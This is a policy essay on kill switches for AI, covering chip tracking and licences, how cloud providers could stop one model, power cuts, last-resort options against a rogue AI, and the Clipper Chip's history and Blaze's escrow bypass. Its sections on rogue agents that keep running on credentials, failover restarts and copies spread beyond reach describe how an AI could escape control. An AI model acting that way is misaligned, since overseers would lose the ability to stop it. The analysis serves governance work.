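Nvidia set out its opposition in August 2025 in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published in English and Chinese. He was replying to Chinese regulators, who had summoned Nvidia executives a week earlier over concerns that its H20 chip might have "tracking and positioning" capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits.

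In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He points out that these GPUs are inside hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a control that could disable them remotely would endanger much more than AI companies. The post calls such controls a gift to hackers and compares them to the Clipper Chip. It was addressed to both the Chinese government, which suspected that the controls existed, and the US government, which was considering requiring them.

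Reber's argument is strong against Foster's boot restrictions but applies much less to location software. Nvidia distinguishes hardware controls from software that the user controls, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that such features "are not hardware backdoors". The group adds that the software would reveal nothing about a customer's models or data, and that Nvidia already collects more revealing information, such as power consumption. It also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text is less reassuring on that last point because it includes reports of failed checks and a central record.

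An owner who controls the software can also turn it off. The warning sign is then a chip that stops responding, and someone has to report it to the government. The June text made the reporting rule optional, which may have weakened the tracking system more than any technical limit does.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location verification would make the chips less secure. Any new code can contain a flaw, and a map of the world's AI chips could help thieves or an enemy's air force find them. But a hacker who broke into software that only reports location could not turn the chips off unless the flaw also gave access to the firmware.

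Later events have undermined the claim that tracking may not be possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's conduct since then is better evidence than his recollection.

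On 30 November Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses operating data and communication delays to assess whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia hasn't given a start date or shown that the tool can catch a customer who is trying to cheat.

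### Would foreign buyers stay away?

The commercial objection is that foreign customers will avoid American chips if they suspect hidden controls, so the United States would lose sales and influence. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025, and in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200 chips.

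It is hard to attribute much of this to suspicion, because Washington was restricting sales over the same period and Beijing wanted to promote its own chip industry. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, more than a year after the regulators voiced their doubts.

Smuggling is further evidence that Chinese buyers want the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, and more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smuggling continues. But these buyers weren't choosing chips with a mandatory location check, so their purchases don't show that they would accept one. The Action Fund also estimates that Huawei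 could make only 200,000 AI chips a year when Chinese demand for the H20 alone was 1.8 million. Customers facing such a shortage may buy from a supplier they distrust, then leave once they have an alternative.

Nvidia's tracking requirement is a better test for the rest of the world. The company has more to lose from foreign distrust than anyone, yet it has made tracking a condition for some foreign customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must also join a monitoring programme to become official partners. If Nvidia expected tracking to drive these buyers away, it would have had a strong reason to wait until Congress required it. However, it announced the requirement three days before Huang's hearing, so it may have been more concerned with senators' reactions than customers'.

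Buyers could also benefit from tracking. The June text asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips that have security mechanisms. A Malaysian data centre that now struggles to get a licence might readily accept location checks in exchange for one. If the law hurt sales, the Secretary could waive its requirements, but only after finding that they were also inconsistent with national security and that existing export powers hadn't solved the problem.

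None of this evidence covers chips that a foreign government can turn off. Tracking burdens an honest buyer little, but a remote off switch would make the buyer's whole business depend on staying on good terms with the US government. European politicians already complained about this kind of dependence after the Fable 5 order in June. The commercial objection is therefore fairly weak against the location checks in the Chip Security Act but much stronger against the operating licences that Foster wants next.

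## Could one model be switched off in a data centre, and what would keep running?

Location checks and chip licences apply to a chip no matter which model it is running. To stop only one model, somebody has to know which machines are running it. The cloud provider that owns the machines usually knows a lot about its customers but very little about their software. It can easily close an account, but picking out one model inside that account is much harder without the developer's help.

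### What a cloud provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they record about their customers' computing.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
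| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The code, the data and the model itself | Usually not | The provider can't normally inspect them |

A provider can often work out from these records what kind of job a customer is running. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanges little data with the outside world, while a model that serves the public receives requests and sends replies all day. In one set of experiments, software distinguished between jobs using ten network designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the software would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran standardised jobs on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate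 could be too high, because a provider that screened 1,000 customers for one model and wrongly flagged 5% of them would have about 50 innocent customers to investigate.

A network design is also much less specific than a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they would produce much the same activity on the chips.

The provider could look at the customer's files, but Heim and colleagues report that providers don't do this without permission except to maintain the machines or when the law compels them. A court order might therefore let the provider find out which model is running. This might not work if the customer uses confidential computing, in which a protected area of the processor keeps code and data unreadable to others, including the machine's owner, while they are in use. Nvidia's H100 has this feature. Confidential computing wouldn't stop the provider from turning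 the machine off.

Confidential computing could also make a targeted shutdown easier. Combined with remote attestation, it could let a customer prove which model it was running without revealing the weights. A provider could demand this proof from anyone renting a large cluster, since a customer with something to hide wouldn't volunteer it. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested the technique for this purpose in commercial use.

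Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", but cutting off a particular model as "currently not possible" without seeing the customer's code or data. These ratings apply to customers who rent machines and install their own software. However, a cloud company that offers ready-made models as a service knows which models it is running.

### Stopping one model, step by step

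Suppose a government orders a developer to stop a model that runs in six data centres belonging to two cloud providers, and all three companies cooperate. Their engineers would have four main jobs:

1. Find every copy. The developer's records should show which machines have loaded the model, and the providers can compare these with their billing records. The search has to include test copies, spare copies waiting to start, and any that the developer has licensed to other firms.
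2. Revoke access. The developer refuses customers' requests and cancels any credentials, including those held by AI agents, that could start new copies.
3. Block automatic failover. Cloud software often treats a stopped copy as a fault and starts a replacement, sometimes in another region. The engineers set the required number of copies to zero and turn off any rule that redirects traffic to a spare site.
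4. Stop the jobs. The scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, ends the model's processes and frees the chips' memory. The engineers then lock the stored weights so that nobody can reload them, while keeping them for investigators.

If engineers stop the jobs before blocking failover, the system might restart the model while they are still stopping the remaining jobs. After the shutdown, providers can check the power readings, because a machine draws considerably more power when working than when idle. This is only a rough check, since another job may have taken over the chips.

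In June Anthropic may have needed only the second step. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes the company as having cut off access at the application layer, the software between users and the model. That was enough for officials who feared misuse, because nobody outside the company could send the model a request. This would not stop a rogue agent, which could keep working without customers if it still had a machine, credentials and a network connection.

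The first step is much harder if the developer refuses to help or has lost control of its own systems. The provider may then have to close the developer's whole account, which stops everything it runs there. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, but they would have gone down too if a cloud provider had closed Anthropic's account. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as reducing a suspicious job's computing power while someone investigates. These would limit the damage from a mistake, but a dangerous model would keep running, though more slowly.

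Spreading the work over several providers creates another problem, since each sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid automatic reporting. They want providers to keep records in a standard form that regulators can combine. They would apply the same rules to AI companies that own their data centres, but there the provider and the developer are the same firm, so officials have nobody independent to ask.

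### Cutting the power to a shared building

A power cut avoids the identification problem because nobody needs to know which machine is running what. In a building with many tenants, it would also cut off:

- other developers' models, and the businesses whose products depend on them
- hospitals, banks, shops and government agencies that keep records or run software there
- people far away whose services rely on a database or login system in the building
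- everyone using the targeted model for something harmless

*Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (Messieh, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes critical infrastructure as increasingly dependent on cloud computing. Shutting down a data centre to protect infrastructure from an AI system could therefore disable some of that infrastructure. Well-prepared customers would have software that automatically moves their services to another site. This would help a hospital, but the same software could restart the dangerous model elsewhere.

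If one AI company uses a whole data centre, cutting the power would mainly affect that company and its customers, but it would still stop all of the company's models there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Anthropic as the user of one such site, Colossus 1, a very large data centre that SpaceXAI owns.

A Texas law already requires some data centres to accept disconnection, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in 2025, deals with "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders cuts because there isn't enough electricity for everyone. Data centres and other large, non-critical users on the main Texas transmission grid must accept these cuts, according to Utility Dive. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* says the duty applies to those served at transmission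 voltage and connected after 31 December 2025. Utilities must develop procedures for the cuts and install any equipment needed, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The law's rules for connecting to the grid usually apply to customers with more than 75 megawatts of demand at a single site, though the state regulator may lower that threshold, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. Under a separate, voluntary scheme, customers using at least 75 megawatts can agree to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when asked. The firm's analysis, republished by Mondaq, says they must get at least 24 hours' notice.

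Texas officials couldn't lawfully use firm load shed just because a model was dangerous. But the law shows that a state can require the equipment and procedures for cutting off a data centre to be in place before an emergency, which is much of what a power-based kill switch would need. A data centre can satisfy the grid operator by switching to its own generators and keeping every chip running, so a kill switch law would have to cover the generators too. Texas requires large applicants to disclose whether they have backup generation for at least half of their demand, so officials could find out which new sites would probably keep running through a power cut.

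### Who could tell a provider to close an account?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have given it some control over foreigners' cloud accounts (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

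The rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce make providers close or restrict some accounts. These could belong to a foreign person with a record of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or to people in a country where such abuse was common. The department would have had to investigate first, so the rule would have worked poorly as an emergency switch. It also would not have let Commerce close an American customer's account. Identity checks could still save time in an emergency, because officials would know whom they were dealing with.

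Some commenters told the US Commerce Department that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. They are probably right about small accounts. Heim and colleagues expect the checks to work better on the biggest customers, because so few can afford the computing for the most advanced AI that a provider could investigate each one as thoroughly as banks investigate high-risk clients. They would also check Americans who train such models, since those models can be dangerous too.

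The rule appears to have stalled. It relied on two presidential orders. President Trump repealed one of them, the 2023 order behind the AI training reports, at the start of his second term, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The identity checks and account closures relied on an older order from January 2021. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule. Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final version since.

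The US government can already affect foreign accounts through sanctions. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but said it had never suspended its services to the court. Public reports don't make clear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. Disconnecting a named person was technically easy, but a model running inside a customer's account is harder to identify because it isn't labelled by name.

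The dispute added to European worries about depending on American providers. In a survey by Proton, 74% of respondents feared losing access to services, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that Britain was giving foreign powers and technology companies "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. Proton and Civo both sell alternatives to American services, so they benefit from this fear. But Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 overnight, and an emergency power to close accounts would give them another reason to consider other providers.

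### Copies out of reach

Even if a targeted shutdown stopped all the developer's copies of an open-weight model, everyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running it. A cloud provider could close accounts that were running the model if it could identify them. The government would need a separate order for a company running the model on its own servers, and the company could ignore it.

In *The Wrong Lever*, the Substack writer adakonig argues that shutdown orders make this problem worse because they push customers towards models that nobody can turn off. The essay cites a fall of nearly 3% in the Nasdaq share index in the week that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight rival to the leading Western models. This is weak evidence, because investors were worried that cloud companies would spend less on data centres, which tells us little about what Anthropic's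 customers did after June. But a business that lost Fable 5 without warning does have a good reason to keep an open-weight model as a spare, and it would still be running after the next order.

Stolen weights would also survive a shutdown. Heim and colleagues think ordinary cloud security, done well, can stop most opportunistic thieves, but "almost certainly" can't stop expert attackers backed by a state. A state would have the chips to run the stolen model. If officials then switched off the original, they would take it away from honest users, including people defending against the thief, and leave the thief's copy untouched. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues urge governments to protect model weights better. Better protection has to be in place before an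 emergency, because a shutdown order can't retrieve a stolen copy.

The US government has some power over data centres abroad. An American cloud company can shut down its machines in Ireland or Singapore if the government orders it to, although local law may conflict with the order. The government has less power over foreign companies. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, warned that the 2024 identification rule would fall short because foreign cloud providers were outside the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. The paper recommended agreeing common requirements with allies.

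The US government has some influence over foreign providers because they need American chips. Under the export rule of November 2026, a data centre that was already renting a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for a significant amount is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. The threat of restrictions could persuade an operator to drop a customer, but it wouldn't shut down a model immediately in an emergency.

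The export rule could even reduce American control in the long run. IAPS cites reports that China could remotely rent computing equal to 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total by about 60%. A Chinese model running on rented American chips in Malaysia depends on an operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. If the rule pushes the same model onto Huawei chips in China, the United States would have nobody to pressure. Export controls are meant to limit how much computing China gets, which may well be worth more than being able to cut it off later, but the two aims conflict here.

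### How long would old chips matter?

A law requiring switches in new AI chips would not cover chips already sold, but their share of total computing capacity would shrink quickly if the market kept growing. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If additions kept growing at that rate, total capacity would also double about every nine months.

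Suppose every new chip has a switch from a certain day. Chips without one would make up half of total capacity after nine months, a quarter after 18 and an eighth after 27. Their share after t months is 2^(−t/9), which falls below 10% after about 30 months. This ignores retirements, which would lower the share faster.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, although they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Each row of the table starts from the same stock, and only sales after the mandate takes effect differ.

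| Capacity sold per quarter | Half of capacity has a switch | 90% of capacity has a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 months | 9 months | 30 months |
| Doubles every 18 months | 11 months | 44 months |
| Stops growing | 13 months | 117 months |

If sales stopped growing, half the stock would still have switches in about a year, but reaching 90% would take nearly ten years. All these figures also assume that every manufacturer complies, including Huawei, which an American mandate could not ensure. The periods begin when manufacturers ship the new chips. If redesigning the leading chips takes one to four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimated for their guarantee processor, and sales keep growing, reaching 90% would take about three and a half to six and a half years from the start of work.

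Even a small share of the world's AI computing power can be a large amount. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If every AI chip sold after that had contained a switch, 90% of the world's AI computing power would have one in mid-2028, but 15 million H100 equivalents would still lack one. That is about 21 times the computing power Epoch AI gives for the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world. At the current rate of growth, every nine months of delay in adding switches doubles the computing power without one.

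Those older chips would be spread among many owners, which would hinder a secret training project much more than it would hinder someone running a few copies of a stolen model.

### A few developers in known places

Supporters of a kill switch can concede these gaps but argue that it would still cover the models that matter most. The most capable models belong to a few developers and run largely in huge data centres that outsiders can identify. Epoch AI publishes the location, owner and user of many of the largest centres. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so a US order to them could reach most of the world's AI computing.

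This reply works well for a newly released closed model. A dangerous ability will often appear first in such a model, and stopping it could give software companies time to fix the flaws it had found, or give officials time to investigate. The benefit lasts until an open-weight model catches up or someone steals the weights. The reply is also weaker against a model that is already trying to escape. The 29% of computing outside those five companies equalled more than 4 million H100s, and a runaway model needs only enough to run a few copies of itself.

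*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer ways to attack society. A cloud shutdown could help in the costly cases if it came before the model spread, but it would do little once copies were running on machines that nobody could find.

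### Last resorts against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three actions the United States might take alone and quickly if an AI system had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A pulse at full strength could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a metal-sided building without windows would cut the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50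 to 100 detonations, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations might damage power grids more than the computers it was aimed at. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back, while an AI system with shielded machines or backups might recover. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate.

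Shutting down the internet would slow the spread of copies and make it harder for them to coordinate. The United States could try to corrupt the routing instructions that direct traffic, disrupt the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. Vermeer expects all of these to be very difficult and unlikely to work completely, because the internet has many alternative routes and much of it is in other countries. A shutdown would also disrupt essential services, and losing the connection would not by itself stop copies that were already running.

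The remaining option is to release other AI programs to fight the rogue one. Vermeer discusses "digital vermin" and "hunter/killer AI", which could be more selective than a nuclear pulse or a global internet shutdown. Nobody knows whether these programs would defeat a sophisticated AI, and their makers might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, and puts most emphasis on preventing that situation. Vermeer also wants governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis. For the nuclear option, a warning sent after the first detonation would probably come too late.

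## What happened to the Clipper Chip, and does the comparison hold?

The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip for telephones that the US government announced in April 1993. It scrambled calls well enough to keep out eavesdroppers, but the government kept copies of the keys so that investigators with a court order could still listen. Hardly anyone bought it, and by the end of the decade the government had dropped both the chip and the schemes that followed it. Nvidia and other opponents of AI kill switches cite Clipper as a warning against building government controls into hardware. The warning is fair, but the reasons Clipper failed apply much better to some kinds of kill switch than to others.

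### Why officials wanted it

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone who owned the same device. It used DES, a cipher the government had already approved as a standard. Blaze (2011), who worked in AT&T's research laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement for the device's encryption. AT&T agreed to use the government's chip and recalled the original model. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new model.

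The FBI had been worried about encryption for some time. A classified 1992 report, quoted by Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip on 16 April as part of a voluntary programme. It said encryption protects business secrets and private conversations but also shields terrorists and drug dealers. It also said the chip would preserve the police's existing legal power to listen without adding to it. To get the market started, the Attorney General would buy several thousand devices, and the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993) told her to pay for them from a fund of forfeited assets.

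In February 1994 the Commerce Department made the system a federal standard. The department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the standard in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), which describes use of the devices as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies.

### How an investigator would have listened

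The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES. A panel of outside experts, invited by the government to examine Skipjack, estimated that in 36 years trying every Skipjack key would cost the same as trying every DES key did then. The extra 24 bits multiply the number of keys by 2^24, or about 17 million, so the price of computing would have to halve 24 times to make up the difference, which would take 36 years if it halved every 18 months.

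For each call, the two phones agreed on a new session key, which encrypted the conversation. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key. When the manufacturer programmed the chip, the government stored the unit key in two parts, one at NIST and one at the Treasury Department, an arrangement called key escrow. Neither part was useful alone, because recovering the unit key required comparing the two bit by bit and writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed.

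At the start of an encrypted call, the chip sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to check the field. The sending chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that every compatible chip shared. The receiving chip wouldn't decrypt the call until it had a valid field.

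An investigator would have followed these steps:

1. Get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and record the call along with its access field.
2. Decrypt the field with the family key, which reveals the serial number and the session key, still encrypted.
3. Send the serial number and proof of the legal authority to the two agencies, which each return their part of the unit key.
4. Combine the parts and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
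5. Decrypt the call with the session key.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret mainly to protect this access. According to NIST, publishing the cipher would have let other companies make compatible devices without the escrow feature. The standard also required hardware, because users can easily change software.

Commenters found weaknesses in the safeguards before anyone had attacked the chip. A device's unit key never changed, so agents who obtained it for one call could decrypt any other call they recorded from that device, earlier or later. The two agencies were also less separate than they seemed, because the manufacturer entered both parts of the key in a single programming session, and whoever entered the second part might be able to read the first. NIST acknowledged that the separation would depend on administrative rules because the chip did not enforce it, but said later designs could do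 better.

### How Matt Blaze got around the escrow

The NSA invited Matt Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with a newer chip that used the same escrow system. It also agreed to let him publish whatever he found. Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a genuine access field.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that very little stopped a Clipper user from faking the field that carried the session key for investigators. A receiving chip didn't know the sender's unit key, so it couldn't tell whether the session key hidden in the field was real. It could only check that the checksum matched the call. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could program a computer to feed random fields to the user's own chip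 until it accepted one, and then send that one. The call would have the full protection of Skipjack encryption, but investigators who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless session key.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued in June 1994, pointed out that the attack didn't let an eavesdropper read anyone's messages. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the search would take 28 minutes, far too long to wait for a phone call to connect. Both points are correct, though a delay matters much less for email or stored files, which the Tessera card was meant to protect. NIST added that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would more likely use a different device or encrypt the call a second time. This was probably true too, but it undermined the case for the chip, because if criminals could avoid escrow that easily, the government would mostly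 be able to listen to people who hadn't tried to stop it.

The flaw was fixable. Doubling the checksum to 32 bits would have lengthened the search from 28 minutes to about three and a half years, while the access field would have grown only from 128 bits to 144. Blaze showed that the NSA, despite its expertise, had built a strong cipher but skimped on the part that enforced the government's access. He did not prove that key escrow is impossible.

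### The opposition

NIST had asked for public comments in July 1993 and received 320. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) counts only two in favour. This count overstates the independent opposition, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of the comments by email and forwarded them. More than 80% of the responses from companies and individuals repeated the group's arguments.

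Another campaign group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, delivered a petition with more than 47,000 signatures to the White House. Its press release, *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*, called it the largest electronic petition yet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the total eventually passed 50,000.

A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994 found that 80% opposed the Clipper Chip once they had been told about it, according to a *Time* article reproduced in *Quote of the day* (Huffman, 2008). That result must depend partly on how the pollsters described the chip. In the same poll, two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving wiretaps, which is probably a better guide to public opinion.

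Buyers weren't interested either. The AT&T device cost more than $1,000. The government was its only major customer, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's note accompanying a photograph of the device. No other company released a full product based on the system.

The government then tried to make key escrow more acceptable. In July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies. That October it offered to let software companies export 56-bit encryption, up from 40 bits, for two years if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", the new name for escrow. The export licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. More than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to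 work on the idea, but their commitment was doubtful. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company was a founding member, wrote in *The New York Times* in 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's whole lives.

### What the experts concluded

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study that Congress had ordered. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government gradually relax export controls without abolishing them. It also found that people could debate encryption policy sensibly without classified information. This weakened a common argument for escrow, that critics would change their minds if they knew what the intelligence agencies knew.

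In a 1997 paper, nearly a dozen security experts, including Blaze and two pioneers of modern cryptography, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examined the newer proposals. They concluded that adding key recovery to a system makes it less secure, more expensive and harder to use. A group funded by the technology industry had organised the paper, but its argument is technical and doesn't depend on who funded it. A recovery system adds people, databases and procedures that all have to work securely, and ordinary users benefit little from it.

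The FBI revived the idea of government access to encrypted data in 2014, when Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default. The next year, Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and a dozen others argued in *Keys Under Doormats* that such access would do even more damage than it would have in the 1990s. It would make systems more complicated and create stores of keys for criminals to attack. It would also conflict with the newer practice of deleting each session key after use so that someone who steals a key later can't read old messages.

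The arguments about complexity and attractive targets also apply to a kill switch, but the argument about deleted keys doesn't, because stopping a chip doesn't require anyone to keep the means of reading old messages.

### What ended key escrow

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper Chip. Jarvis and Martin disagree. They interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute, including former NSA and White House officials, and none named the flaw as the decisive reason. The government also kept pursuing key escrow for about three years after Blaze's paper. The two accounts are partly about different things, since the original chip had failed well before the government gave up on escrow. Blaze himself thinks escrow would have failed without him, because the store of keys was too tempting a target and software could already encrypt at almost no cost.

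Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive argument was American companies' warning that foreign customers would never buy products the US government could unlock. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. That ended any hope of an international system in which everyone's products had the same feature. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". One former NSA official disagreed, giving more weight to privacy protests and to court rulings that treated computer code as speech.

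The timing supports Jarvis and Martin, though eleven interviews about events more than 20 years earlier can't settle the question. The policy faded soon after the international rejections of 1997. In September 1999 the White House removed nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products. The standard formally remained in effect, unused, until NIST withdrew it as obsolete in 2015, according to the archived copy of NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994).

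### A device that has to resist its owner

Clipper and a chip licence are most alike in that both have to work even if the hardware's owner tries to defeat them. NIST estimated that the Clipper Chip's casing would protect its secrets for one to four years against specialist laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. That would deter somebody with one telephone, but not somebody with 10,000 AI chips, which cost far more than the attack.

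The damage from such an attack depends on whether the chip contains secrets shared with other chips. Every compatible Clipper device contained the same cipher and family key, so a laboratory that extracted them could have helped everyone build devices without escrow. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes security blocks that contain no secrets, so an attacker who opened one chip would still have to modify each of the others.

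Blaze's guessing trick wouldn't work on a chip licence either, because a modern digital signature is far too long to guess. The way he found the flaw is still relevant, though. The official reviewers had studied and praised the cipher, but Blaze, an outsider, found the weakness in the enforcement feature once he could experiment with a working card. Chip licences haven't had that kind of test. Congress should want one before relying on them, with experts as free to publish their findings as Blaze was.

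### What a stolen key could do

Key escrow required the government to keep a secret key for every device sold. NIST expected the system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Anyone who stole the family key and both parts of a phone's unit key could have listened to that phone's calls without its owner knowing.

A chip licence doesn't need such a database. Each chip's private key stays inside the chip, and the regulator keeps only the matching public keys, which are no use to a thief. The regulator's one important secret is its own signing key. A thief who stole it could license smuggled chips, which would defeat the system's purpose, but couldn't use it to turn off anyone else's chips, because existing licences would remain valid and the regulator could keep issuing new ones. To cause a shutdown, the thief would have to stop the renewals, perhaps by disabling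 the regulator's computers.

A chip that stopped on receiving a signed command would be much closer to what Clipper's critics feared, because someone who stole a single key could shut down chips around the world. Licences are therefore safer if the key is stolen, and they are also harder for an owner to evade.

Clipper's main safeguard would be harder to copy than it looks. Each unit key was split between two agencies, so the government couldn't listen unless both agreed. If two agencies had to sign every chip licence, it would be harder to issue licences improperly, but either agency could shut down chips by refusing to sign, or just by having a computer failure. To require both to agree before a shutdown, the system would have to let either renew a licence alone, and then a thief would need only one agency's key to renew licences.

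### Listening is secret and stopping is not

A wiretap is useful only if the target doesn't know about it, so Clipper's opponents had to worry about abuses they might never discover. A shutdown is much harder to hide. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5, its customers found out that evening, four members of Congress sent questions within a week, and Legion LegalTech sued after 11 days. So the argument that nobody can check on the keyholders is a good deal weaker against a kill switch.

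Officials could still use the switch as a threat. A company that depends on renewed licences might agree to a request it would otherwise refuse, and the public would see nothing unusual because no chip had stopped. Slowing the chips slightly would also be less obvious than halting them.

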